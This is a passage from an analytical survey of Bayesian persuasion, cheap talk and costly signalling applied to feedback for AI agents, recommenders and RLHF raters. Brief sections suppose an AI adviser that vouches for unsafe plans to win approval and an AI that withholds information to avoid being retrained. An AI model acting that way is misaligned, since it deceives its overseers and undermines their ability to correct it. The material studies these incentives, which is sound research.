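The user will often want to break her own rule. When a task doesn't need permission, flagging it would still make the agent ask her a question, so she is tempted to flag it anyway. If she always gives in, the agent stops asking. She could avoid the temptation by writing the rule into software, or by giving fixed guidelines to labellers who don't care how often the agent asks.

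Ordinary guidelines tell labellers to treat similar cases alike, with no random element. Kamenica and Lin (2024; a different Lin) show that, in general, the sender benefits from commitment if and only if she benefits from randomising, so if a rule without a random element were the best she could commit to, she could do just as well with cheap talk. This result requires the receiver to have a finite number of actions, so it doesn't cover a lamp with a continuous dial. For randomly drawn preferences, the chance that commitment has no value is at least 1/4 with two actions and 1/27 with three, and it approaches those figures as the number of possible facts grows.

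As Kamenica and Lin point out, a school that values being able to commit to a grading policy must therefore prefer to grade unfairly. Similarly, the 3/7 rule flags some tasks but not other, identical ones. A labelling team might reasonably refuse to work this way, and its quality checks would probably count the extra flags as errors.

The agent must also be unable to see the random choice. Suppose the software flags every task on three days of the week and only those that need permission on the other four. Over a week, it flags each kind of task as often as the 3/7 rule does. An agent that ignores the calendar asks permission for roughly 60% of tasks. One that notices the pattern ignores the flags on the first three days and follows them on the other four, so it asks permission for roughly 17%, fewer than if she flagged honestly all week.

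The same calculation shows that commitment needn't be perfect if the agent can't see the pattern. A labeller could ignore an honest guideline three times in seven, flagging tasks regardless of what she sees, and the agent would still ask on 60% of tasks. If she ignored it half the time, the agent's posterior after a flag would fall to 46% and it would never ask.

The standard model assumes that the receiver understands how the sender produces her signals. A reward model trained on comparisons is normally given the labels but not the guidelines behind them. A developer could include the guidelines in the agent's instructions, but the agent would still need evidence that the labellers followed them. If an agent takes labels at face value, the user doesn't need to persuade it in this sense, because she could flag every task and the agent would ask every time.

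She also has to know the agent's prior. If it is 0.29 instead of 0.3, a flag under the 3/7 rule raises it only to 0.488, and the agent never asks. Flagging two fifths of the other tasks would be safer because it works with either prior, and the agent would still ask about 58% of tasks.

### Agents that learn from experience

An agent may be able to learn what a flag means without knowing the rule or the prior. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies a repeated game. In each round, the agent first decides how it will respond to every possible signal, using only what happened in earlier rounds. The sender then chooses a signalling scheme, sees the fact and sends a signal. Afterwards, the agent gets feedback, such as its own payoff.

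The agent never sees the user's feedback rule, so announcing the rule can't affect how the agent responds. Persuasion and cheap talk therefore become the same game. The user no longer needs to commit to a rule, because the agent learns from her track record. It learns how often asking after a flag is worthwhile if she keeps flagging in the same proportions, and it eventually stops asking if she starts flagging everything.

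The results depend on how well the agent learns. Its *regret* is how much more reward it could have received by using the best fixed response to each signal. A *no-regret* algorithm makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero. A *no-swap-regret* algorithm meets a stricter standard, under which the agent also shouldn't be able to gain by replacing every instance of one choice with another. For example, it shouldn't have done better by taking some other action every time it asked a question after a flag.

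Let *U*\* be the sender's best payoff with commitment and a perfectly rational receiver. Lin and Chen prove that, once the average regret is small enough, a sender who uses a fixed scheme against a no-regret agent can get at least

$$U^* - 4B\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{2}{p_0}\right)\frac{\delta}{G}} ,$$

and that no sender can get more from a no-swap-regret agent than

$$U^* + 2B\left(1+\frac{2}{p_0}\right)\frac{\delta}{G} .$$

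Here δ is the agent's average regret (or average swap regret in the second formula), *B* is the largest size of the sender's payoff, and *p*₀ is the smallest prior probability of any fact. For each action, there must be some belief at which it beats every other action by at least *G*.

In the permission example, *B* and *G* are 1 and *p*₀ is 0.3. If δ is 0.0001, the formulas give a lower bound of 0.49 and an upper bound of 0.602, compared with the 0.6 the user would get with commitment. The lower bound is looser because an agent can often make mistakes that each add little regret. Under the exact 3/7 rule, the agent gains nothing by asking after a flag, so it could refuse every time without regret. The user has to flag fewer of the other tasks to give it a clear reason to ask.

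Lin and Chen use a game with these payoffs to show that a loss of this kind is unavoidable. In the permission example, their result implies that the user can guarantee at most 0.6 − 2√(0.6δ) + δ, and a short calculation gives the rule that reaches this limit.

| Agent's average regret, δ | Share of other tasks to flag | Agent asks at least | With honest flags, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 42% | 58% | 30% |
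| 0.01 | 32% | 46% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 18% | 30% | 25% |

Persuasion gets the person giving feedback nearly twice as many questions as honesty does if the agent learns well, but the guaranteed advantage is small if it learns badly.

These results assume that each fact comes from the same distribution throughout and that the agent has no private information. The agent also needs feedback from a source other than the flags, because if it learns only from them, it can't discover that half of them are unnecessary.

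### A sender who changes the rule

A sender might try to do better by building up trust and then exploiting it, like the professor Lin describes, who recommends honestly at first and later recommends everyone. In the permission example, suppose the agent asks after a flag as long as its total gain from doing so is positive. Over 1,000 tasks with honest flags, it gains 300 points. If the user then flags everything, the agent loses 0.4 points per task on average and stops asking after another 750 tasks. By then it has asked on about 1,050 of 1,750 tasks, which is 60% again.

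She gains nothing because the agent has only two options. The only alternative to each mistake was the other option, so an agent with no regret also has no swap regret. With a third option, an agent can have no regret but still have swap regret. Lin and Chen prove this for *mean-based* learners, which nearly always choose an option that would have earned close to the most in past rounds with the same signal. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

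The following example is adapted from their proof. Half of all tasks are routine and half are sensitive. The agent can act alone, ask, or hand the task to the user.

| | Act alone | Ask | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's payoff, routine task | 0.01 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent's payoff, sensitive task | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| User's payoff, routine task | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| User's payoff, sensitive task | 0 | 2 | 0 |

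With a fixed rule, she can't average more than 0. She gains from the agent's questions only if more than half of the tasks it asks about are sensitive, but then it prefers to hand them over.

Now suppose there are 4,000 tasks. For the first 2,000, she marks routine tasks blue and sensitive ones red. The agent learns to act alone on blue and hand over red, and she earns nothing. Then she swaps the colours. Acting alone on blue tasks had earned the agent only 10 points in total, so it stops doing so after 10 sensitive tasks. Handing over blue tasks still looks very bad because of the first half, so it asks about the remaining 990, and she earns 1,980 points. It keeps handing over red tasks almost until the end, because doing so had earned it 1,000 points. She averages about 0.5 points per task.

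A no-swap-regret learner would change its behaviour sooner, because handing over would have beaten asking almost every time it asked about a blue task. According to Lin and Chen, no strategy can beat *U*\* by more than a vanishing amount against such a learner, even if the sender knows the learner's algorithm. A developer who worries that users will manipulate an agent therefore has a reason to prefer this kind of learning. But the guarantee can fail if the agent has private information.

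### Persuading an agent that chooses noisily

Some agents understand the rule but don't always take the better action. Suppose the assistant chooses with Boltzmann noise. At a belief *p*, asking is worth 2*p* − 1 to it, so it asks with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(2p-1)}} .$$

The user's payoff is now a smooth S-shaped curve, and its concave closure gives the best rule as before.

| Agent's rationality, β | No flags | Honest flags | 3/7 rule | Best rule | Share of other tasks flagged under the best rule |
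|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 41% | 41% | 41% | 15% |
| 5 | 12% | 30% | 30% | 38% | 21% |
| 20 | 0% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 31% |
| Perfectly rational | 0% | 30% | 60% | 60% | 43% |

The 3/7 rule loses all of its advantage if there is any noise. It leaves the agent with a belief of 1/2, where a noisy agent is equally likely to ask or go ahead, so it asks about only half of the flagged tasks. The best rule flags fewer tasks than the 3/7 rule, which makes each flag more convincing. At β = 1, the agent's choices are so random that flags hardly affect them.

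An agent's beliefs can also be wrong. Lin and Chen show that if its posterior is off by at most ε and its payoffs range from 0 to 1, the action it picks is at most 2ε worse than the best one. In the permission example, if the posterior might be off by 0.05 in either direction, the user should aim for a posterior of 0.55 after a flag. She can then flag 35% of the other tasks, and the agent will ask about 55% of all tasks. For small errors of this kind, her loss grows in proportion to the error, which is slower than it grows when an agent sometimes takes the wrong action at random.

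### Proposals to align AI by persuasion

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, propose using Bayesian persuasion to influence AI systems whose goals differ from people's. The human, as sender, designs her signals so that the AI, as receiver, prefers the action she wants. Both start from the same prior. Zhang and colleagues think this would be most useful where people can't control an AI directly. Their position paper includes no experiments, and they acknowledge that modelling the AI's beliefs and designing effective signals would be difficult.

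A more basic limit is that persuasion changes an agent's beliefs but not its goals. The office assistant responds to flags because it gains something by asking when it needs permission. If it didn't care about permission, the human's payoff would be 0 whatever the assistant believed, and no signalling scheme could raise it. Persuasion also requires the human to know something relevant that the AI doesn't. She may well know her own preferences better, but that helps only if the AI's goals already give those preferences some weight.

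Zhang and colleagues suggest that the human and the AI could update their beliefs and strategies repeatedly until these stop changing, but they don't prove that this will happen. Extra rounds also don't remove the constraint of Bayes plausibility. However many signals the user sends about a task, the agent's final posteriors must still average 0.3, so the agent can't ask about more than 60% of tasks.

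Their proposal follows the standard model in assuming that the receiver's objective is known, but a misaligned AI's objective may not be. Suppose the user doesn't know whether the assistant needs a belief of 1/2 or 3/4 before it asks. Aiming for 1/2 gets her questions on 60% of tasks if 1/2 is enough and on none if it isn't, while aiming for 3/4 guarantees questions on 40%. She should therefore aim for 1/2 only if she is more than two thirds sure that it is enough. Gan, Ghosh and Teh (2024) point out in *Persuading a Credible Agent* that with many possible objectives, finding even an approximately optimal scheme is NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable if she can first ask the assistant what it wants and give it a reason to answer truthfully.

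Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried a version of the idea on language models in *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion*. For each maths or programming problem, a model wrote seven hints. A small advisor model learned to send signals about which hint to use, and the researchers gave a receiver model one hint drawn from the resulting posterior. The table shows average accuracy across 11 receivers on each test.

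| Hints given | School maths | Competition maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 7.1% | 30.6% |
| All seven | 40.8% | 11.6% | 29.2% |
| One at random | 43.5% | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| One, with GPT-2 as advisor | 47.6% | 11.2% | 32.5% |
| One, with Phi-2 as advisor | 53.2% | 12.7% | 35.6% |

Choosing the hint clearly helped. The headline gains, such as 22.5% for Phi-2 on school maths, are relative to giving a random hint. The strongest receiver, which had also written the hints, improved on that test only from 73.5% with no hint to 75.4%. Phi-2 was smaller than nearly all the receivers, but it scored 56% by itself, more than all but one of the others. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from stronger models helping weaker ones.

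This is an early experiment with old models, and it doesn't test human feedback. The advisor's goal was a correct answer, so it had no reason to withhold anything. The receivers didn't have to interpret the signals, because the procedure turned each one into a hint. The results show that a small model can learn to choose useful prompts, but not that a person could steer a misaligned agent by committing to a signalling scheme.

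### The AI as the sender

Other recent work reverses the roles. Yachbes and Tardos consider an AI that knows the answers to *n* yes-or-no questions and advises a human who is trying to guess them. The AI wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible, and it commits to whichever signalling scheme achieves this best. If she could expect *R*₀ correct answers without advice, she can expect at most

$$\frac{n + R_0}{2}$$

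with it. Since *R*₀ is always at least half of *n*, the AI's advice can never improve her score by more than 50%.

If the answers are independent, she gains nothing. For example, if each of ten independent questions has a 30% chance of being "yes", she gets seven right on average with or without the AI. When the answers are related, advice about one can reveal something about another, and the AI's best scheme may happen to help her. In the best case Yachbes and Tardos constructed, which has six questions, her score improved by a factor of 39/31, or about 26%. The largest possible improvement is therefore between 26% and 50%.

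In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI is again the sender. One open question is how people could get more information out of a model they know is trying to manipulate them. Another arises because developers can change an AI's objective by retraining it, whereas economists usually treat the sender's objective as fixed. An AI that knows it can be retrained might choose what to reveal to avoid being changed. According to the agenda, AIs may also be better than people at making credible commitments, because they could share some of their code.

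The permission example suggests one way to get more information out of such an AI. Suppose an AI wants approval for all of its plans, but only 30% are safe. Approving a safe plan is worth 1 to its supervisor, and approving an unsafe one is worth −1. If she approves any plan that is at least 50% likely to be safe, the AI will vouch for every safe plan and 3/7 of the unsafe ones. She then approves 60% of plans, half of them unsafe, and gains nothing on average. If she requires a 75% chance of safety, the AI can vouch for only 1/7 of the unsafe plans, and she gains an average of 0.2 per plan. If she requires certainty, the AI does best to vouch only for safe plans, and she gains 0.3. She must then reject even plans that are probably safe, so this time the receiver, the supervisor, needs to commit.

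## Feedback that costs the person something

A person who can't commit to a feedback rule may still make her feedback believable by giving something up for it. Cheap talk requires no sacrifice, so anyone who would gain from a message can send it. Much everyday feedback does require one. A viewer might turn down a video she would have enjoyed, or spend time on a dull video to get more on the same subject.

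Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied how employers learn about applicants who have little reason to describe themselves truthfully. In his example, some workers produce 1 and the others produce 2, and the employer can see only how much education each has. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 1/2, and it doesn't change what they produce. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers do without education, and the more productive ones get exactly *y*\* units, if

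$$1 > 2 - y^* \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 - \frac{y^*}{2} > 1 .$$

Both conditions hold for any *y*\* between 1 and 2. Educated workers then do produce 2, which confirms the employer's belief. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

An accurate signal can still be wasteful. With *y*\* = 1.5, the more productive workers keep 1.25 after paying for their education, and the others get 1. If the two groups are equally large and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone 1.5, which leaves both groups better off.

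Spence's two groups get the same pay rise, so their costs have to differ for the signal to separate them. A cost that is the same for everyone can also separate people if some gain more than others. In the version of Farrell and Rabin's job example where everyone claims high ability, the demanding job pays every applicant 2, while the undemanding job pays 0 to applicants with high ability and 1 to those with low ability. The demanding job is therefore worth 2 more to applicants with high ability but only 1 more to those with low ability. If claiming high ability cost 1.5, only applicants who had it would make the claim.

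### Steering an algorithm that wants attention

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, examines how much a user must give up to steer an algorithm that maximises engagement. The user's preferences are partly inconsistent, with a deliberate process ("system 2") deciding whether she engages with a recommendation and an impulsive one ("system 1") deciding for how long. If she always spent time in proportion to what she gained, maximising her engagement would also serve her well.

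In one of Shirali's examples, a listener wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens to an average of 10 songs if she accepts the singer and 5 if she accepts calm music. Accepting the singer is worth 0.8 to her, accepting calm music 1, and refusing 0. Other users, the fans, get more from the singer's songs than from calm music. The same person may be a working listener in the morning and a fan in the evening.

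An algorithm that knows she is working still prefers to recommend the singer if she always accepts. If she accepts with probability *f*, the singer brings it 10*f* songs per recommendation, and calm music brings it 5. She therefore has to accept the singer less than half the time. In general, if 1/α(*a*) is the average engagement with the tempting item and 1/α(*b*) is the average for the better one, the condition is

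$$f(a) < \frac{\alpha(a)}{\alpha(b)} .$$

At the start of a session, the algorithm doesn't know which kind of user it has. It knows only how common each type θ is, and it updates these probabilities λ_θ after every acceptance or refusal. Let *E*_θ(*s*) be the average engagement that a recommendation of item *s* brings from users of type θ, counting refusals as zero. Shirali proves that the algorithm's best response is to recommend the tempting item if and only if Σ λ_θ *h*_θ is at least zero, where

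$$h_\theta = \big[E_\theta(a) - E_\theta(b)\big] \times \frac{1-\gamma_A}{\big(1-\gamma_A f_\theta(a)\big)\big(1-\gamma_A f_\theta(b)\big)} .$$

The bracket is the extra engagement that the tempting item gets from users of type θ. The discount factor γ_A is the weight the algorithm gives to later steps, and the fraction equals 1 if only the next step counts. The theorem assumes that all users always accept the item they like best and refuse the other item either often enough to deter the algorithm from offering it or not at all.

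Each type's behaviour therefore works like a weighted vote. A working listener who always refuses the singer contributes −5, and a fan who always refuses calm music contributes 10. If everyone refuses in this way, the algorithm starts with calm music only if working listeners outnumber fans by more than two to one. If working listeners make up three quarters of users and the algorithm looks only one step ahead, it still starts with calm music as long as they accept the singer less than one time in six.

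### How far ahead the user must look

If working listeners are less common, the algorithm starts every session with the singer. A working listener then has two sensible choices. She can accept and keep getting the singer, or she can refuse once and lose 0.8. Because fans never refuse the singer, refusing shows that she isn't a fan, and she gets calm music for the rest of the session.

Let γ be the factor by which she discounts each later step. Accepting is worth *r*(*a*)/(1 − γ) to her, and refusing is worth γ*r*(*b*)/(1 − γ), where *r* is her reward from each item. She refuses if γ is greater than *r*(*a*)/*r*(*b*). Shirali writes this in terms of her *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead she looks:

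$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r(b)}{r(b) - r(a)} .$$

Shirali calls the smallest sufficient horizon the *burden of alignment*. In the example, it is 5 steps. A listener who looks further ahead than that gets the algorithm to serve her interests. If she doesn't, she accepts the singer every time, which serves the algorithm's objective.

Over 100 recommendations, the far-sighted listener earns 99 points and the short-sighted one earns 80. The far-sighted listener gives up points only once, while the short-sighted one falls further behind with each recommendation. Shirali proves that, in this case, a user's total loss from short-sightedness stays below a fixed limit if and only if her horizon meets the condition. This holds whether the algorithm chooses the first item or the user comes across it at random.

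Users have to look furthest ahead when the two items are nearly as good as each other. If the singer were worth 0.95 instead of 0.8, the listener would have to look more than 20 steps ahead, even though she would lose only 0.05 from each wrong recommendation. Users may therefore put up with many small losses that they would have avoided if each had been larger.

### A small costly click

Refusing the singer gives the algorithm information but also deprives the listener of a song she would have liked. Shirali considers a button that separates these two effects. Clicking it takes effort *c* and brings no direct benefit, but the algorithm can detect the click.

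When the algorithm offers the singer, the working listener can now click and still accept just under half the time. The click shows that she isn't a fan. Her remaining refusals matter too, because an algorithm that expected her to accept the singer every time would keep recommending the singer even if it knew she was working. Writing ρ for α(*a*)/α(*b*), which is 1/2 here, her expected reward on this step is ρ*r*(*a*) − *c*, or up to 0.3 if the click costs 0.1. Without the button, she would get nothing on that step. The horizon she needs falls to

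$$\frac{r(b) - \big(\rho\, r(a) - c\big)}{r(b) - r(a)} .$$

| Reward from the tempting item | Horizon needed without the button | With a click that costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 12.5 |

This result holds when the algorithm chooses the first item and the click costs less than ρ*r*(*a*), which is 0.4 in the main example. Shirali also assumes that nobody clicks on the item they like best.

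The formula implies that the button works better when clicking has a lower cost. In the main example, the horizon falls to 3 steps as the cost approaches zero, and the button no longer helps at a cost of 0.4. In Spence's model, by contrast, education had to be costly enough to put off the less productive workers. The fans need no such deterrent, because clicking like the working listeners would get them calm music, which they don't want. A service would need to make the click costly only if it led to something that everyone wanted, such as fewer adverts.

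### What the algorithm has to know

These theorems assume that the algorithm has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves and responds optimally. Shirali considers this reasonable because modern services have a lot of behavioural data. But those data describe past behaviour. If earlier working listeners accepted the singer 80% of the time, the algorithm will predict 8 songs from the singer and 5 from calm music, so it will recommend the singer even to someone it has identified with certainty as working. A listener who refuses every time may have identified herself correctly and still not get what she wants until the algorithm updates its model of people like her.

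The model is a leader-follower game in which each type of user commits to a way of behaving and the algorithm adapts to it. A single listener can hardly make such a commitment, and system 1 may well interfere. The model also assumes that users know how rewarding each item is and that their aims stay fixed during a session. The algorithm uses only whether someone engaged, not for how long, although a real service would record both.

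Shirali suggests that the same conflict can arise with chatbots. An operator that charges for each call benefits from long conversations. These also suit a student who wants to learn, but an engineer may just want a quick answer. A therapy chatbot might keep someone talking by validating her feelings while delaying her progress. These examples illustrate the model and aren't evidence of how chatbots behave. An operator could also reduce the burden directly by giving the algorithm another objective, such as users' long-term benefit, though it would then have to infer that benefit from their behaviour.

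### Costs without a conflict of interest

Spence (2001), in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, remarks that signals are not very complicated when both parties have the same incentives. But a user of a recommendation service often signals her preferences by consuming something, and the choice she would enjoy most may mislead the service about them. To teach it accurately, she may have to choose something she would enjoy less, even if the service is designed only to please her.

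Suppose a new listener enjoys both folk songs and chart hits but would much rather hear folk in the long run. Playing a hit is worth 1 point to her now. If it also raises the chance that the service settles on hits by 5 percentage points, and that outcome would be 40 points worse for her, the expected later loss is 2 points. That is more than she gains now, so she should skip the hit even though she likes it.

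Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, analyse this problem with a model in which users and the service share the same goal. The service first shows new users a variety of content, then settles on one kind for each user based on what they consumed, taking their choices at face value. Haupt and colleagues prove that some users will depart from their real tastes if they care enough about the future. The proof requires that the service recommends at least two kinds of content, that nobody is indifferent between those kinds, and that everyone likes some but not all items of every kind.

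They also give an example in which a minority shares one taste with the majority. Minority users avoid mainstream content they would enjoy, because the service could then misclassify them as majority users. They also consume content associated with their own group that they don't like. The example's numbers are unreliable, because the formula for the size of the "minority" makes it more than half of all users. The example is therefore more useful for illustrating why people might hide a common taste than for estimating how much they would lose by doing so.

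Their proposed remedies include an automatic incognito mode, in which the service promises to ignore mainstream content when it learns about a user. She could then play a hit without affecting her recommendations. Explicit feedback, such as a "show me less of this" button, works similarly to Shirali's click, because users can express a preference without changing what they consume. The service could also show new users more informative content, or assume that minorities are somewhat larger than they appear in its data.

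Hiding a taste can also help both sides. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a user who avoids clicking on a few unusual comedy videos she would enjoy, because those clicks would mislead the platform about her general taste. Both she and the platform do better than if she had clicked on everything she liked.

### Evidence from users of recommendation services

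In a survey that Haupt and colleagues ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, nearly 60% of respondents said they actively influenced what TikTok showed them. Some described giving something up to do this. One made sure to watch videos in the "correct" category to the end, even when they didn't interest her, and to skip videos in the "wrong" categories. Another kept an interest in religion off TikTok because the app seemed too frivolous for it.

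These are people's own accounts of what they do, whereas the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues measured behaviour directly. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions, and half expected personal recommendations from the start. In the first session, everyone used the player as they would a service like Spotify. Before the second, a third were told that likes and dislikes would now count for more, a third were told the same about listening time, and the rest were told nothing about the algorithm. The player chose songs at random throughout, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from differences in its recommendations.

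The researchers analysed data from 657 of the 750 participants, after excluding people with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. The table shows the average changes per person in the second session.

| | Likes and dislikes | Songs skipped within 5 seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told that likes matter more | +2.9 | no significant change | no significant change |
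| Told that listening time matters more | −3.0 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Expected recommendations | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

The first two rows compare people with those who got no information about the algorithm, and the last compares people who expected recommendations with those who didn't. The standard error for each change in likes and dislikes was about 0.7, so these effects are clear. People who heard that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, 1.8 times the 6.4 rated by people who heard that listening time mattered. The paper's abstract gives this ratio as 1.9.

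Likes fell in the second row even though the instructions for that group didn't mention them. This suggests that people normally assume a music service learns from likes, and use the button less once they think something else counts. There was only weak evidence that they varied their listening time more to make up for it.

People who expected recommendations also spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues interpret this as moving quickly through the songs to give more feedback, instead of enjoying them for longer. If so, people gave up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm. The coloured-tile experiment couldn't show this because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. But skipping a song only brought up another random one, so the listeners may have given up very little. The researchers didn't measure how much participants would have enjoyed the songs they skipped.

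The extra effort was greater among people who stood to gain more from it. Expecting recommendations led frequent users of music services to give 4.7 more likes and dislikes, and infrequent users to give 1.5 more (p = 0.03 for the difference). Age made less difference overall, but people under 35 mainly skipped more songs, while older people mainly used the like and dislike buttons more. These comparisons are less precise than the main results because only about 200 participants were infrequent users.

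In the survey afterwards, one person said they hated a particular song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others left a playlist running for a day or two to get similar music recommended, browsed in private mode or kept several accounts. The estimate that 47% of participants steer their own services is rough. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

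*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) takes the opposite view, that users' strategic behaviour is probably quite limited because people have little capacity to work out how their actions affect a complex system. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary users do adapt, but the researchers told participants what the algorithm took into account, which real services rarely do. It also can't show how many individuals adapted, since it compares group averages. Participants might behave differently on news or job platforms, and neither this experiment nor the TikTok survey covered chatbots. Cen and colleagues leave open whether people who steer an algorithm get better recommendations.

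## Several people teaching one agent

A developer who tunes a language model usually fits one reward function to comparisons from many raters. Even a rater who wants the model to serve the whole group may gain by exaggerating her preferences, because this moves the pooled result towards her view. The lamp's tenant exaggerated because the agent's objective differed from hers. Here the agent's objective includes every rater's preferences, but those preferences conflict with one another.

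### Averages and medians

Suppose three people tell a shared assistant how cautious to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ana wants 0.2, Ben wants 0.5 and Chloe wants 0.6, and each prefers a result closer to their own number. If all three report honestly and the assistant uses the mean, it settles on 0.43. If Chloe reports 1.0 instead, the mean rises to 0.57, which is closer to the 0.6 she wants.

Ana then has a reason to report 0, which brings the mean to 0.5. Now nobody can gain by changing their report, because Ben has exactly what he wants and Ana and Chloe are already reporting the ends of the scale. The assistant can't correct for their exaggeration, because people who wanted 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would send the same three reports.

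Using the median removes the incentive to exaggerate. With honest reports the median is 0.5, and it stays there if Chloe reports 1.0. She can move it only by reporting less than 0.5, which takes it further from her ideal of 0.6. Ana can only move it upwards, away from her ideal, and Ben already has his.

| Rule and reports | Result | Sum of squared distances from the three ideals |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, everyone honest | 0.43 | 0.087 |
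| Mean, only Chloe exaggerates | 0.57 | 0.140 |
| Mean, Ana and Chloe exaggerate | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| Median, everyone honest | 0.50 | 0.100 |

Taking the median gives people no reason to misreport their preferences when a group is choosing a single number and each person prefers results closer to their ideal. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, trace this result to the economist Hervé Moulin and note that it holds even when people coordinate their reports. But a language model's behaviour has many features, and raters usually compare answers instead of reporting numbers.

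### How pooled comparisons become votes

Raters' comparisons depend on things the reward model never sees, such as who the rater is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this *hidden context*. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the standard method of training a reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is how often each answer beats the others on average. Borda count is also a voting rule under which voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

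Suppose five raters compare answers A, B and C. From best to worst, three rank them A, B, C and the other two rank them B, A, C. If those two pretend that A is the worst answer, B wins.

| Reports | A's Borda count | B's Borda count | C's Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B's two supporters rank A last | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| A's three supporters also rank B last | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

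B's supporters lie only when they compare A with C, so someone who checked their ratings of B would find nothing wrong. If A's supporters retaliate, A wins again, but C comes a close second even though all five raters consider it the worst answer.

A rater can gain by misreporting her preferences even when the agent fits a separate reward function to each rater. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, which can be put in terms of brevity and warmth. One rater values only brevity and the other only warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both qualities, while answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. An agent that maximises the raters' total reward chooses A, which is worth 1/2 to each of them. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, A appears to be worth nothing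 to her. The agent then chooses B, which is worth 3/4 to her and nothing to the other rater.

A similar lie can mislead an agent that tries to help whichever rater is worst off. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one rater claims to care intensely about a feature that neither she nor anyone else values. The agent then gives up nearly all of the group's payoff for an outcome that is only slightly better for her.

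### The price of ruling out every lie

A learning method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with *k* raters achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total payoff in the worst case, however much data it has.

Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem about voting. If a rule can select any of three or more outcomes and no voter can gain by lying, the rule must always follow the same voter. A rule that uses chance can also pick at random which voter to follow, or restrict the choice to a fixed pair of outcomes.

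Suppose each of three raters has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others. A fourth answer is worth 0.99 to all three. The agent would produce a total value of 2.97 by giving the fourth answer, but only about 1 by following any one rater or picking a rater at random.

### A median of estimated preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the agent can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. The agent could then combine B's brevity with A's warmth in the example with two answers, so the first rater would gain nothing by pretending to dislike warmth. This is a strong assumption because real answers involve trade-offs, such as between explaining every step of a proof and being as brief as possible.

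Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature, using only her own comparisons.
2. It finds the range of weights that would be plausible for her given those comparisons.
3. For each feature, it takes the median weight across raters, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. It chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

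If the estimates were exact, nobody could gain by lying. With limited data, an estimation error can change a median from positive to negative, which leaves some room for manipulation. With high probability, a rater's gain from misreporting is at most

$$C\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Here *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons each rater makes, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and *C* is an unspecified constant. The quantity κ_i is smaller when rater *i*'s comparisons cover more of the behaviours the agent might adopt. Quadrupling *n* would roughly halve the bound.

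If everyone reports honestly, the average payoff falls short of the best possible by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}} .$$

κ\* measures how well the raters' comparisons cover the best behaviour, using the rater with the worst coverage. The first term falls as the number of raters grows, but the second rises. If the number of raters doubles, each has to make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing. The unspecified constants make it impossible to work out from these formulas how many comparisons a real project would need.

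### Strong preferences count no more than weak ones

Under the independence assumption, the agent maximizes a feature if its median weight is positive and minimizes it if the median is negative. The method therefore amounts to a majority vote on each feature, in which every rater has equal influence regardless of how much they care.

Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer more caution, with a weight of 0.1, and 40% strongly prefer less, with a weight of −1. The agent can set caution anywhere from −1 to 1. The median weight is 0.1, so it chooses 1, and the average payoff is −0.34. Choosing −1 would have averaged +0.34. Adding more raters with the same mix of views doesn't help. The first term in the bound above relies on a large group's median approaching its mean, which happens when weights are spread symmetrically but not when they are this lopsided.

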